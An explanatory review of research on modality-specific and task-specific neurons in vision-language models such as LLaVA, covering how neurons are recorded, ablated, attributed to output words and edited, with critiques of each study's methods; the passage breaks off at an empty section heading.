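# Modality-specific and task-specific neurons in vision-language models

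## What a neuron is in a vision-language model, and what makes one specialised

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. It can answer a question about a photograph, read a sign or write a caption. In the most common design, a vision encoder feeds a large language model through a small connecting network (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*). The language model, called the decoder, usually began as a text-only model. Once the parts are connected, vectors from pixels pass through the same layers and the same individual units as vectors from words.

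Researchers have been asking whether some of those units serve mainly images, some mainly text, and some a single task such as counting. The question matters for model editing. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, edited facts inside several VLMs and found that a correction often held when they asked with a picture and text together but failed with text alone. Their explanation is that the two kinds of query rely on different neurons. Whether that is right depends a good deal on how one defines a neuron and what counts as relying on different ones.

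### From a photograph to an answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open VLM with a simple architecture that many neuron studies use. For example, the 7-billion-parameter version of its successor, LLaVA-1.5, might receive a photograph of a red bus and the question "What colour is the bus?"

The photograph goes to the vision encoder, CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and produces 576 vectors, one per patch (*Imp*, 2024). A projection then converts these into vectors that fit the decoder, called image tokens. In the original LLaVA, the projection is a single matrix multiplication, H = W·Z, where Z holds the encoder's vectors, W is a learned matrix and H holds the results. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a two-layer network (Liu, Li and colleagues,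 *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). In one configuration described in *X-LLaVA* (2024), the projection converts 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each into 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers each, the length of a word vector in that language model.

A tokeniser splits the question into words and word pieces, and a lookup table supplies a vector for each one, called a text token. The image tokens and text tokens form one sequence, which goes through the decoder, a language model named Vicuna-7B with 32 layers, as *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) notes. The decoder turns its final vector at the last position into a score for every word piece in the vocabulary. If "red" has the highest score, the model adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

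Liu and colleagues first trained only LLaVA's projection, keeping the encoder and decoder frozen, and then trained the projection and decoder together. So every neuron in the decoder had processed only text before it received its first image token. Any preference these neurons have for images must have come from the later training, or from the way the projection maps images onto vectors that the decoder could already handle.

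### What a neuron computes

Each token position carries a vector through the decoder, and each layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. For layer l the update is

h(l) = h(l−1) + attn(l) + ffn(l)

where attn is the contribution of attention and ffn that of the feed-forward layer.

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the ones before it, and adds a weighted sum of vectors derived from them. The position of the word "bus" can therefore receive information from the image tokens that cover the bus. The feed-forward layer processes each position separately, using the vector there to compute an update that is added to the same position.

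The neurons are the hidden units of the feed-forward layer. In the older, ungated form the layer computes ffn = W_out σ(W_in x), where x is the normalised vector at that position and σ a simple nonlinear function. For neuron n,

activation: aₙ = σ(wₙ · x)

contribution to the stream: aₙ oₙ

where wₙ is the neuron's row of W_in and oₙ its column of W_out. The vector wₙ determines what the neuron responds to, and oₙ determines what it adds when it responds. *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) cites a well-known reading of these pairs, by Geva and colleagues, as the keys and values of a memory. (It also cites work that extends the word "neuron" to parts of the attention matrices. Most studies of VLMs stay with the feed-forward layer.)

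Vicuna and many newer decoders use a gated form, SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two input vectors, pₙ and qₙ. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, spell it out. Without the bias terms it amounts to

gate input: uₙ = pₙ · x

second input: vₙ = qₙ · x

activation: aₙ = SiLU(uₙ) = uₙ / (1 + e^(−uₙ))

contribution to the stream: aₙ vₙ oₙ

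The activation is the SiLU of the gate input, before the multiplication by vₙ. SiLU keeps the sign of its input, so the activation is positive exactly when the gate input is. A large activation can still have little effect if vₙ is close to zero, and if vₙ is negative, the neuron adds oₙ with its sign reversed. SiLU also outputs small negative values, down to about −0.28, so a neuron that counts as inactive can still contribute a little.

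Ablation means switching neurons off and measuring what changes. Zhao and colleagues multiply a neuron's activation by zero at every token, which removes its contribution and leaves the rest of the layer's formula unchanged.

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 352,256 neurons, 11,008 in each of its 32 layers, according to *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025). Each neuron has an activation at each token, so one image of 576 tokens with a 20-token question yields about 210 million activations, too many to inspect individually. Researchers usually summarise them by activation probability, the share of tokens on which a neuron's activation is above zero. A neuron that is positive on 461 of the 576 image tokens and 2 of the 20 text tokens scores 0.80 for images and 0.10 for text. Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024) object in *MINER* that this measure counts how often a neuron is active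 but ignores how strongly, so frequent faint activity can outrank rare but large activations.

### Selective, necessary, exclusive

Three claims about the neuron in that example each need their own evidence: that it is a visual neuron, that the model needs it for images, and that it is used only for images. Papers often move from one claim to the next without separate evidence.

A neuron is selective if it responds more to one kind of input than to others, which recorded activations are enough to establish. It is necessary if performance falls when researchers remove it, a test called ablation. It is exclusive if it serves nothing else, and showing this requires that the ablation also leave a broad range of other tasks unharmed. Zhao and colleagues distinguish selectivity from exclusivity. They looked for neurons with a relative preference for one culture, and they state that such neurons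 need not be dedicated to it.

The invented numbers below show how much the claims can differ. In each of three hypothetical VLMs, a researcher has picked 1,000 neurons that respond mainly to image tokens and 1,000 that respond mainly to text tokens. The neurons are equally selective in all three models. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, first on questions about images and then on text-only questions.

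| Neurons switched off | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 / 60 | 70 / 60 | 70 / 60 |
| 1,000 at random | 70 / 60 | 69 / 60 | 70 / 59 |
| 1,000 image-preferring | 69 / 60 | 42 / 35 | 41 / 59 |
| 1,000 text-preferring | 70 / 59 | 45 / 33 | 68 / 34 |

In Model A, the neurons are selective but not necessary. Other neurons may do the same work, or the selected ones may add little to the residual stream. In Model B, both sets are necessary, since removing either does far more damage than removing random neurons. But removing either set harms performance on both kinds of question, which suggests that these neurons do general processing and are more active on one kind of token.

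Only Model C passes a dissociation test. Removing its image-preferring neurons lowers performance only on image questions, and removing its text-preferring neurons lowers it only on text questions. The test needs both results because the first alone could mean that image questions are more fragile, and that any well-chosen damage might affect them first.

Even Model C's results do not establish exclusivity. Suppose the researcher also tests translation, and accuracy falls from 55 to 30 without the image-preferring neurons. Those neurons then serve translation as well, which the table could not show because it left that task out. No list of tasks is complete, so "serves nothing else" can only mean "serves nothing else that anyone has tested". The result also applies to about 1,000 neurons as a group, so it does not show that each of them would pass alone.

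Real experiments often don't follow this design in full. In their main tests, Huang and colleagues switch off the neurons for all modalities at once and compare the result with switching off a random set. A fall in performance then shows that the chosen neurons are necessary for something, but the same fall would appear in both Model B and Model C.

### What "modality-specific" can mean

Studies also differ on what a modality-specific neuron is specific to. The most direct definition is based on tokens. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* labels a neuron visual, text or multimodal according to whether it responds strongly to image tokens, text tokens or both. Huang and colleagues also classify neurons by token, with a separate class for the special markers that a model inserts between parts of the input.

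Fu and colleagues classify neurons by the type of input that triggers a fact. They ask about the same fact in text alone, using the entity's name; with an image and a phrase such as "the person in the image"; and with both the image and the name. For each version, they score every neuron by how strongly it pushes the model towards the answer word, and keep the top 50, 100 or 1,000. In InstructBLIP, another VLM, the text-only and image sets barely overlap (0.018 for the top 50 and 0.022 for the top 1,000), while the image and image-plus-name sets overlap at about 0.93. This agrees with earlier work, cited in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), in which VLMs recalled facts less well from pictures than from names and used separate circuits for the two.

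The score in that study comes from the activation at the last token of the prompt, which is a text token in all three versions, so a neuron can count as "visual" without ever responding to an image token. Adding the name to an image question hardly changes the set of neurons, while removing the image changes nearly all of it. The neurons may therefore reflect whether the prompt contains an image more than how the model finds the fact. Testing a question that includes the name alongside an irrelevant image would help distinguish these explanations.

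For models that produce images as well as text, *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Fang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) classifies neurons by output. It identifies which neurons support the text a model writes and which support the image it produces. A typed request for a drawing of a dog contains no image tokens, but neurons that support the drawing would still count as image neurons. Because definitions differ between papers, one neuron can have three different labels in three papers without any of them being wrong.

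Attention undermines the definition by tokens, which otherwise looks the cleanest of these definitions. An image token is purely visual only when it enters the decoder. In every layer after that, text positions later in the sequence can take in information from it, so a neuron that responds at the word "bus" in layer 20 may be responding to the colour of the bus in the photograph, yet it would still count as a text neuron. Image positions can also absorb parts of the question when the question comes first, as it sometimes did in training because Liu and colleagues placed it before or after the image at random.

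Huang and colleagues acknowledge that attention blends the modalities, but they assume, as an approximation, that most information stays within the set of tokens it came in with. In support, they report far more attention within each set than across sets. This supports the assumption less than it seems to, because a little attention across sets may carry all the information an answer needs. In their own example, a question about a licence plate, a small part of the image is enough for the answer. They list the assumption among their limitations.

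*Too Late to Recall* (2025) describes earlier patching experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B, in which researchers copied internal vectors from one run of the model into another and checked whether the output changed. Image tokens no longer influenced the output beyond the middle layers. The answer still depends on the picture, which suggests that the relevant visual information has moved to text positions by then. The kind of token a later-layer neuron responds to is therefore a poor guide to the kind of information it handles.

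### Mixed neurons and the top 1%

Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* finds many neurons with mixed responses. As an imagined example, a neuron might respond to bicycle wheels in photographs and to legal phrases in text. A researcher who tested this neuron only on photographs of streets would take it for a bicycle neuron. Switching it off may also make the model worse at reading contracts, but nobody will notice unless the tests include contracts. One response is to use sparse autoencoders, which look for learned combinations of neurons instead of single neurons.

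Researchers who study single neurons usually score all of them and keep the highest-scoring ones. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping the top 1% gives 3,522 neurons. The researcher chooses that cutoff, so the number of neurons kept doesn't show how many are specialised. It would be 3,522 whether the decoder had ten thousand specialised neurons or none, because some neurons always score highest, if only by chance.

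For each of 25 cultural groups, Zhao and colleagues selected the top 1% of neurons in the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They did this once by activation probability and once by a method based on entropy, which measures how evenly a neuron's activity spreads over the cultures. They then switched off each set and compared the change in accuracy on the matching culture with the change on the others. Under both rankings, the two changes differed by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Switching off the neurons ranked highest by activation probability changed about 17% of the model's answers, but the effect was similar for the matching culture and the others, so that ranking had mostly selected neurons that are active whatever the culture. Another way of scoring the same recordings did separate the cultures, so a ranking's failure to find specialised neurons does not prove that there are none.

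## Activation recordings of visual, text and multimodal neurons

A simple way to find out what a neuron responds to is to record its activation on many inputs and look at the ones that activate it most. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder. One neuron in that layer responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic drawings of him, and pictures of the word "spider". In 2005, neuroscientists had reported a similar human neuron, which responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her, and her written name.

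Goh and colleagues found units for emotions, regions of the world, colours, art styles and famous people. They checked a sample of 50 units by hand and judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, though each thing they responded to made sense on its own, and the remaining 6% had no clear interpretation.

The link between words and objects also affected CLIP's output. When OpenAI's researchers wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP classified the picture as an iPod with 95.5% confidence. CLIP could also often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron and didn't find one. They suspected that the model stores this information as a direction across many units, which inspecting units one at a time would not reveal.

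Goh and colleagues studied only CLIP's image encoder, so "text" in their work means words that appear in a picture. A VLM's decoder also receives typed text. In LLaVA, a picture of the word "spider" enters the decoder as image tokens, while the typed word enters as one or more text tokens. Suppose a decoder neuron responds to photographs of spiders and to pictures of the word, but not to the typed word. It would resemble the Spider-Man unit, which Goh and colleagues call multimodal, but a classification based on token type would label it a visual neuron.

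*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) found neurons in a language transformer that respond to particular image content. It did not determine how common such neurons are, or how many other neurons respond to only one kind of token.

### Sorting the neurons of LLaVA

Jiaqi Xu, Cuiling Lan and Yan Lu tried to answer this question for LLaVA in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*. They first posted the paper in February 2025, and the ACM Multimedia conference accepted it that year.

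They ran 23,000 image-text pairs through the model and recorded the activations of its neurons on the image tokens and the text tokens. For each neuron, they kept the 50 pairs that activated it most, which they call its top samples, and scaled the activations to a range from 0 to 10. They then used thresholds on the scaled activations to give each sample one of four labels:

- visual, if the neuron responds strongly to image tokens only
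- text, if it responds strongly to text tokens only
- multimodal, if it responds strongly to both
- unknown, if the sample fits none of these

The shares of the four labels among the 50 samples give the neuron four probabilities. For label k, with nₖ samples,

pₖ = nₖ / 50

For example, a neuron with 30 visual samples, 5 text samples, 10 multimodal samples and 5 unknown ones has probabilities of 0.6 for visual, 0.1 for text, 0.2 for multimodal and 0.1 for unknown. These probabilities describe only the neuron's strongest responses. A visual probability of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of the neuron's activity falls on image tokens, or that the neuron has a 60% chance of being visual.

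Xu and colleagues then counted the neurons with one of the probabilities above 80%, meaning that more than 40 of the 50 samples have the same label. The neuron counts below are based on the decoder's total of 352,256 neurons.

| Label of more than 80% of top samples | Share of neurons | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 19,000 |
| Text | 14.2% | 50,000 |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 19,400 |
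| Unknown | 5.7% | 20,100 |
| None of the four | 69.2% | 243,800 |

So about 69% of the neurons don't reach the cutoff for any type. The neuron in the example is one of them, although most of its samples are visual. This group includes both neurons that narrowly miss the cutoff and neurons whose top samples have no dominant type, and the four shares alone don't show how many there are of each.

The count still gives some support to the idea of specialised neurons, since roughly one neuron in five has top samples that are nearly all visual or nearly all text. Xu and colleagues go further in their abstract and describe neurons "responsible for only visual or text information". "Only" is too strong even for the 50 samples they examined, because a neuron can qualify as visual with 41 visual samples and nine of other types. Their description is also a claim about function, which needs evidence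 from ablation.

### How the rule affects the count

The researchers chose the thresholds by hand, and a different choice could give the same recording a different label. Under a simplified version of the rule, for example, a neuron responds strongly to image or text tokens when its highest activation on them exceeds a single threshold. If a neuron reaches 6 on a sample's image tokens and 4 on its text tokens, the sample is visual with a threshold of 5, multimodal with a threshold of 3, and unknown with a threshold of 7.

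The 80% cutoff is a second choice of this kind. Lowering it to 50% would move the example neuron into the visual group, and labeling every neuron by its largest probability would do the same. It would be useful to repeat the count over a range of thresholds and cutoffs. If text neurons outnumbered visual ones by more than two to one throughout, that finding would depend much less on the researchers' choices.

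The numbers of tokens are also unequal. LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into 576 tokens, while a short text may have only 20. Imagine a neuron that has no preference at all and responds strongly to any token, of either kind, with a probability of 0.2%. The chance of at least one strong response is

image tokens: 1 − 0.998⁵⁷⁶ ≈ 68%

text tokens: 1 − 0.998²⁰ ≈ 4%

If one strong token were enough, most samples for this neuron would look visual just because images supply more tokens. Longer captions would narrow the gap, but closing it would take hundreds of text tokens. Requiring a fixed share of tokens to respond could exclude a neuron that responds to a small object, because one strong token is 5% of a 20-token text but less than 0.2% of the image. A fairer comparison would draw equal numbers of image and text tokens and report how the result changes with text length.

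The multimodal label can also miss neurons that respond to both kinds of token, because it requires both responses in the same sample. A neuron with 25 visual samples and 25 text samples responds strongly to images and to text, but in different samples, so its visual and text probabilities are each 0.5 and its multimodal probability is 0. Some of the 69% may be neurons like this, which are multimodal in the ordinary sense, and others may be polysemantic, with one meaning in images and an unrelated one in text.

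### What the top 50 samples leave out

The top 50 samples are about 0.2% of the 23,000. A neuron may respond very strongly to 50 pictures of snow and moderately to text in thousands of other samples. The rule would classify it as visual because none of the moderate responses reach the top 50. If the model also relies on those moderate responses, the label describes only a small part of what the neuron does.

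Goh and colleagues had dealt with this problem for one CLIP unit that responds to Donald Trump. They collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and labelled them by hand. Among images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% related to Trump. At lower levels the unit also responded to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence, and some images, including rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr., pushed its activation well below zero. The top images alone would have shown that the unit detects Trump well, but not these other responses. Labelling 650 images by hand for each of 352,256 neurons would take a great deal of work, but researchers could do it for a few hundred neurons of each type, or sample images automatically from several activation levels.

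The choice of texts also limits the result, because every pair consists of an image and the same kind of caption. If a neuron responds mostly to computer code, arithmetic or legal language, its top 50 samples would contain only its strongest responses to captions, so its label would be a poor guide to its behaviour on other text. Since LLaVA's decoder began as a general language model, there could be many such neurons, and the share of text neurons could change considerably on a broader set of texts.

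Captions also repeat what the image shows, so a neuron that responds at the word "dog" may be responding to the word, to the dog in the photograph, or to the match between them. Running the captions without their images would help tell these apart. A neuron whose response stayed the same would count as a text neuron by a stricter test than the original rule.

### Layers and a second model

Xu and colleagues also sorted neurons by layer and repeated the analysis on InternVL 2.5, another VLM, whose decoder has 32 layers in the version they used. For that model, they treated choosing a neuron's type as a classification problem. Testing a second model is useful because a result from LLaVA alone could reflect how its encoder is attached to its decoder. It does not fix the problems with the rule, which would affect both models.

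Neuron counts by layer show where responses to each kind of token occur, but they are weak evidence of where the model processes visual information. The patching results in *Too Late to Recall* suggest that a neuron in layer 28 of LLaVA-1.5-7B could be classified as visual even though its contribution at the image positions has almost no effect on the answer.

### Can GPT-4o explain the neurons?

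Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, to explain what individual neurons respond to, since a label such as "visual" doesn't specify what in an image activates a neuron. They ranked each neuron's samples by activation, and GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of the neuron from those ranked 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 in the top 20. A simulator then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on the samples ranked 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. For visual neurons, they built their own simulator.

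In a hypothetical example, GPT-4o might explain a neuron as responding to bicycle wheels. The simulator would predict high activations on the patches of a new image that contain wheels and low activations elsewhere. If the neuron responds to spokes of any kind, including those of an umbrella, the predictions would be partly right, and their correlation with the recorded activations would be positive but below 1.

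The average scores were low. For InternVL 2.5, the researchers drew 800 high-confidence neurons of each type and also tried explanations based on five random samples from the full set of 23,000.

| Model and samples used for the explanation | Visual | Text | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, top samples | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.235 |
| InternVL 2.5, top samples | 0.148 | 0.194 | 0.185 |
| InternVL 2.5, random samples | 0.132 | 0.104 | 0.154 |

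A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in activations, and one of 0.16 for less than 3%. Visual neurons have the lowest scores in both models, possibly because they respond to things that are hard to put into words, such as a texture or a position in the image. The simulator may also be bad at predicting activations patch by patch, even from a correct explanation.

An explanation based on five random pairs should be close to useless, because they will seldom include anything that a selective neuron responds to strongly. Giving GPT-4o random samples instead of the top samples lowers the score from 0.194 to 0.104 for text neurons, but only from 0.148 to 0.132 for visual neurons, which keep about 89% of their score. This may be because a vague explanation such as "objects in the foreground" predicts the activations of many visual neurons slightly better than chance. Scoring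 each neuron with an explanation written for a different neuron would show how much of the correlation is generic.

Even the score for top samples is a limited test, because the samples used for testing also come from the neuron's top 20. The simulator has to predict which tokens activate the neuron within inputs already known to activate it, but it doesn't have to recognise inputs that leave the neuron inactive. An explanation such as "animals" could score reasonably well on 20 pictures of dogs, even if the neuron ignores cats and horses. Adding samples that don't activate the neuron would lower the scores of explanations that are too broad.

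These scores are consistent with Goh and colleagues' finding that 76% of units in CLIP were interpretable, because seeing a common theme in a unit's top images is easier than predicting its activation at every token.

### Pruning the unknown neurons

Xu and colleagues also pruned (removed from the network) the unknown neurons and, for comparison, random neurons. This tests whether the unknown neurons are idle or do something that the recordings miss. If the model performs better without the unknown neurons than without an equal number of random ones, the unknown neurons probably contribute less than average on the tasks tested. They might still matter for tasks very different from captioning, since it was on captions that they showed no clear response.

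The random comparison can mislead because a few neurons can matter far more than the rest. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* reports that removing as few as four neurons can make LLaVA-1.5-7B collapse. Suppose a researcher randomly removes 5.7% of the decoder's neurons, to match the number of unknown neurons, and the four critical neurons are among those eligible for removal. The chance of removing at least one of the four is 1 − 0.943⁴, or about 21%, although the chance of removing all four is only 0.057⁴, or about 1 in 95,000. If losing even one does serious damage, roughly one random draw in five would make the unknown neurons look unusually harmless by comparison. Averaging over many draws and reporting the spread would reveal this problem.

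Pruning unknown neurons also doesn't test the main classification. The abstract of the September 2025 version describes recordings, explanations, simulated activations and statistics, but no experiment that removes the visual or text neurons. Without such an experiment, we can't tell whether LLaVA's 19,000 visual neurons behave like those of Model A, B or C in the earlier hypothetical.

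## Tracing a model's output back to individual neurons

Activation recordings show what a neuron responds to, but not whether the response affects the model's answer. Attribution methods start from a word the model produced and calculate how much each neuron contributed to it.

### From an activation to a word

The calculation relies on the residual stream being a sum. At the last position, the decoder takes the dot product of the final vector h(L) with a learned vector eₜ for each word piece t. The result is that word piece's score, or logit:

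logit(t) = eₜ · h(L)

Because h(L) adds up the contributions of all the neurons and attention layers, the logit splits into

logit(t) = Σₙ aₙ (eₜ · oₙ) + attention terms + a term for the starting vector

and the direct contribution of neuron n to word t is

s(n, t) = aₙ (eₜ · oₙ)

The dot product eₜ · oₙ is the same for every input. Calculating it for the whole vocabulary gives a list of the words the neuron promotes when active. Researchers call this projecting the neuron onto the vocabulary.

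In a toy example, the residual stream has three numbers, and neuron A has output vector (2, −1, 0) and activation 1.5.

| Word | Word vector | Dot product with A's output vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0, 0) | 4 | +6 |
| cat | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | +1.5 |
| bridge | (−1, 0, 0) | −2 | −3 |

Neuron A raises "dog" by 4.5 more than "cat", which multiplies the odds of "dog" against "cat" by e^4.5, or about 90.

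A second neuron, B, is in an earlier layer and has output vector (0, 0, 2) and activation 3, so it adds (0, 0, 6) to the stream. The logits of the three words don't depend on the third number, so B's direct contribution to each of them is 0. But if A's input vector is (0, 0, 0.25), A's activation of 1.5 comes entirely from B. Removing B would then lower the logit of "dog" by 6, as much as removing A would, yet a ranking by direct contribution puts A at the top and B at the bottom.

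The formula also ignores the normalisation that decoders apply to the final vector before comparing it with the words. In a gated decoder such as LLaVA's, aₙ must be replaced by aₙvₙ. The studies below write their formulas for ungated layers, so applying them to a gated decoder without including the factor vₙ could give a contribution the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

### Image content into words in a text-only transformer

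In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Sarah Schwettmann, Neil Chowdhury and colleagues investigated whether a language model trained only on text contains neurons that turn image content into words. They used GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers of 16,384 neurons each, and BEIT, an image encoder trained on images without any text. A single linear projection, trained on image captions, converted BEIT's 196 patch vectors into inputs for GPT-J. Both networks stayed frozen, so GPT-J's neurons had not adapted to images, whereas LLaVA's training also adjusts the decoder.

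The projection alone might have translated the images into language. To check, they looked up the five word pieces nearest to each projected vector for 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned images. For one patch of a photograph of a snowboarder, these were "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets". On CLIPScore, a measure of how well a text fits an image, the nearest word pieces averaged 19.17, compared with 19.22 for random vectors and 23.62 for GPT-J's captions. So the image vectors don't lie near the vectors of matching words, and the translation seems to happen inside GPT-J. The vectors must carry the image's content in some other form, since GPT-J can caption the image.

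To find the neurons responsible, Schwettmann and colleagues scored each one on the first noun c of the caption:

g(n, c) = Zₙ × ∂logit(c)/∂Zₙ

Here Zₙ is the neuron's value at an image patch before the nonlinear function, and the derivative measures how much the noun's logit would change if Zₙ changed slightly. It includes every route from the neuron to the output, through attention and later neurons. In the toy example, B gets a score of 6, the same as A. They describe the score as a rough first-order estimate of the effect of ablating the neuron.

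They then projected the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each image onto the vocabulary. Neuron 9058 in layer 12, for example, promotes "swimming", "swim", "fishes" and "water", and responds most to image regions that contain water. About half of the top neurons passed a filter for interpretability, which required at least seven of their ten most promoted word pieces to be English words of three or more letters. The other half included neuron 927 in layer 10, which promotes fragments like "onds" and "rog". *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) lists this neuron among the top 20 for several different images, so a high score alone doesn't mean that a neuron is specific to the image's content.

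The best-matching interpretable neuron for each image had an average CLIPScore of 23.43, compared with 21.74 when the researchers paired neurons with the wrong images. This shows that at least one top neuron usually fits the image, but it is weaker evidence that the typical top neuron does. A separate test on ten ImageNet classes gives better evidence of selectivity. The researchers chose 20 neurons per class using training images, and on new images these neurons were more active for their own class than for the others.

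They also ablated the neurons in order of score. Removing 6,400 of them, about 1.4% of GPT-J's total, lowered the probability of the original noun by 80% on average, while removing 6,400 random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it. Some captions changed after far fewer removals. Removing 50 neurons changed "a man surfing on a wave" to "a man in a kayak on a lake", and removing 1,600 changed it to "a girl in a red dress walking on the beach", but "a cake with a message written on it" remained after 400 were removed.

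This is good evidence that the score identifies neurons the caption depends on. It doesn't show that those neurons are used only for images, because the ablations measured only the effect on captions. Since GPT-J was trained only on text, neuron 9058 presumably already promoted words about water in some written contexts, and the projection then produced image vectors that activate it.

### A score without gradients

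In *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) replaced the gradient with the direct contribution s(n, t), using the activation at the last token before the model writes the word. This avoids the backward pass that gradients require. They had InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl2 and a 40-layer version of LLaVA caption 1,000 Flickr photographs from the SBU Captions dataset, then scored every neuron in each model for each noun in its captions.

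For a photograph of a church, the top neuron in LLaVA promotes "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche". Pan and colleagues used BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, to compare each neuron's ten most promoted word pieces with the noun. They ran the same test on neurons chosen by Schwettmann's gradient score and on those with the highest activations.

| Model | Direct contribution | Gradient score | Highest activation |
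|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.794 | 0.652 | 0.236 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.726 | 0.339 | 0.626 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.730 | 0.620 | 0.360 |

The comparison favours the paper's own score, s(n, t), because it already contains the dot product eₜ · oₙ. A neuron therefore tends to score high for "church" only if it promotes "church", and the test then measures whether it promotes words like "church". The gradient score has no such term, so it can select a useful neuron that affects the output through later neurons and does not itself promote recognisable words.

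Their specificity test has the same problem, because they defined each neuron's related words as the ones it promotes most. In LLaVA, the average contribution to a related word was 3.549, against 0.018 for a random word. This gap shows that the neurons promote a few words much more than others, but not that the neurons stay inactive when the image contains something else.

The tests with changed inputs are less circular. Pan and colleagues shuffled the order of the image patches and found that their method kept more of its top neurons than the gradient method did. They also took five images containing the same concept and counted how many neurons were in the top 100 for all five. The overlap was above 20% in LLaVA and mostly above 40% in the other two models, again higher than with the gradient score. Part of this stability comes from the output word, since eₜ · oₙ is the same whenever the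 model writes "dog". Running the model on a text that leads to "dog" without any image would show how many of the same neurons appear anyway. In LLaVA, they also checked the neurons' activations on image tokens, and in their example the activations are strongest in the regions containing the concept. This is better evidence than the word lists that the neurons are related to images.

Researchers tested whether the neurons affect the output by adding random noise to the output vectors of the top five neurons for a concept. LLaVA had described one image as "a tree with many branches and leaves, set against a blue sky". Adding noise to the neurons for "sky" produced a fluent caption that didn't mention the sky, but adding it to those for "branches" produced gibberish. Adding noise to five random neurons left the caption unchanged. A few top neurons can therefore affect more of the caption than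 the word they were selected for.

Pan and colleagues then replaced the noise with a designed change. For each selected neuron, they looked for a small change Δo to the output vector that minimises

aₙ (oₙ + Δo) · (e_source − e_target) + β × size of Δo

The first term falls as the neuron promotes the target word more and the source word less, while β penalises large changes. The edit therefore moves the output vector in the direction of e_target − e_source and requires no further runs of the model. After an edit from "cat" to "monkey", LLaVA described a white cat in a tree as "a white monkey sleeping in a tree". An edit from "bird" to "cat", made on one image, also worked on another photograph of a bird and left the caption of a waterfall unchanged.

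These edits change the model's words more than what it recognises in the picture. For example, after an edit to replace "cat" with "clock", InstructBLIP described a cat as "a white clock sleeping in a tree", keeping the verb that suited the cat. The method is also limited to one source token and one target token, as Pan and colleagues note.

### Writing a word and drawing a picture

Unlike LLaVA, some models also generate images, so researchers can ask whether the same neurons support the word "dog" and a drawing of a dog. Fang, Bi and colleagues developed a method called NAM to answer this question in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multimodal Large Language Models*. NAM identifies T-neurons, which matter most for writing a word, and I-neurons, which matter most for generating the image. They tested it mainly on GILL, in which a language model passes its final vector to the image generator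 Stable Diffusion, and also on NExT-GPT.

A generated picture has no single logit, so NAM works backwards in steps. A segmentation model first marks the region of the picture that shows the dog, which excludes the lawn behind it. A second tool estimates how much each number in the language model's final vector matters for that region, and the method scales these estimates to lie between 0 and 1. If R is the resulting list of weights, a neuron's direct contribution to the dog is

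s(n, dog region) = aₙ (oₙ · R)

For words, NAM uses the same vocabulary projection as Pan and colleagues, but counts a neuron only towards the word it promotes most.

Fang and colleagues recognised that direct contributions miss neurons that act through later layers. As a substitute for that indirect effect, they scale both the contribution and the plain activation so that each sums to 1 over all neurons, and keep the larger value. This could give a high score to neuron B from the toy example, whose activation is high, but it would do the same for a highly active neuron that has nothing to do with dogs. The weights R are also all positive, so if drawing a dog requires a large negative number somewhere in the final vector, a neuron that supplies it gets a lower score.

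On 1,000 COCO images, both kinds of neuron appeared mostly in the middle and upper layers, and the two sets partly overlapped. For an image of a girl riding a horse, neuron 5318 in layer 23, which promotes "horses" and "horse", ranked first for both the word and the picture. For a dog on a lawn, the word and the picture had different top neurons, although both neurons were in layer 24 and promote "dog" and "dogs". Fang and colleagues conclude that the critical neurons are specific to a modality even when the meaning is the same, but the overlap suggests they are only partly specific.

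NAM's advantage over simpler scores is also modest. In a comparison of the words that T-neurons promote with the input images, NAM scored 0.562 and plain activation scored 0.556, with spreads of about 0.05 and 0.04.

They edited pictures by changing the I-neurons' output vectors so that GILL's final vector for a dog moved towards the one for a cat. NAM's neurons needed a change of size 0.255, compared with 0.259 for neurons chosen by activation and 0.601 for those chosen by a causal method. These sizes measure how efficient the edit is, but testing whether GILL can still write "dog" once it draws a cat instead would be more useful for determining whether text and images depend on separate neurons.

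### Concepts longer than one token

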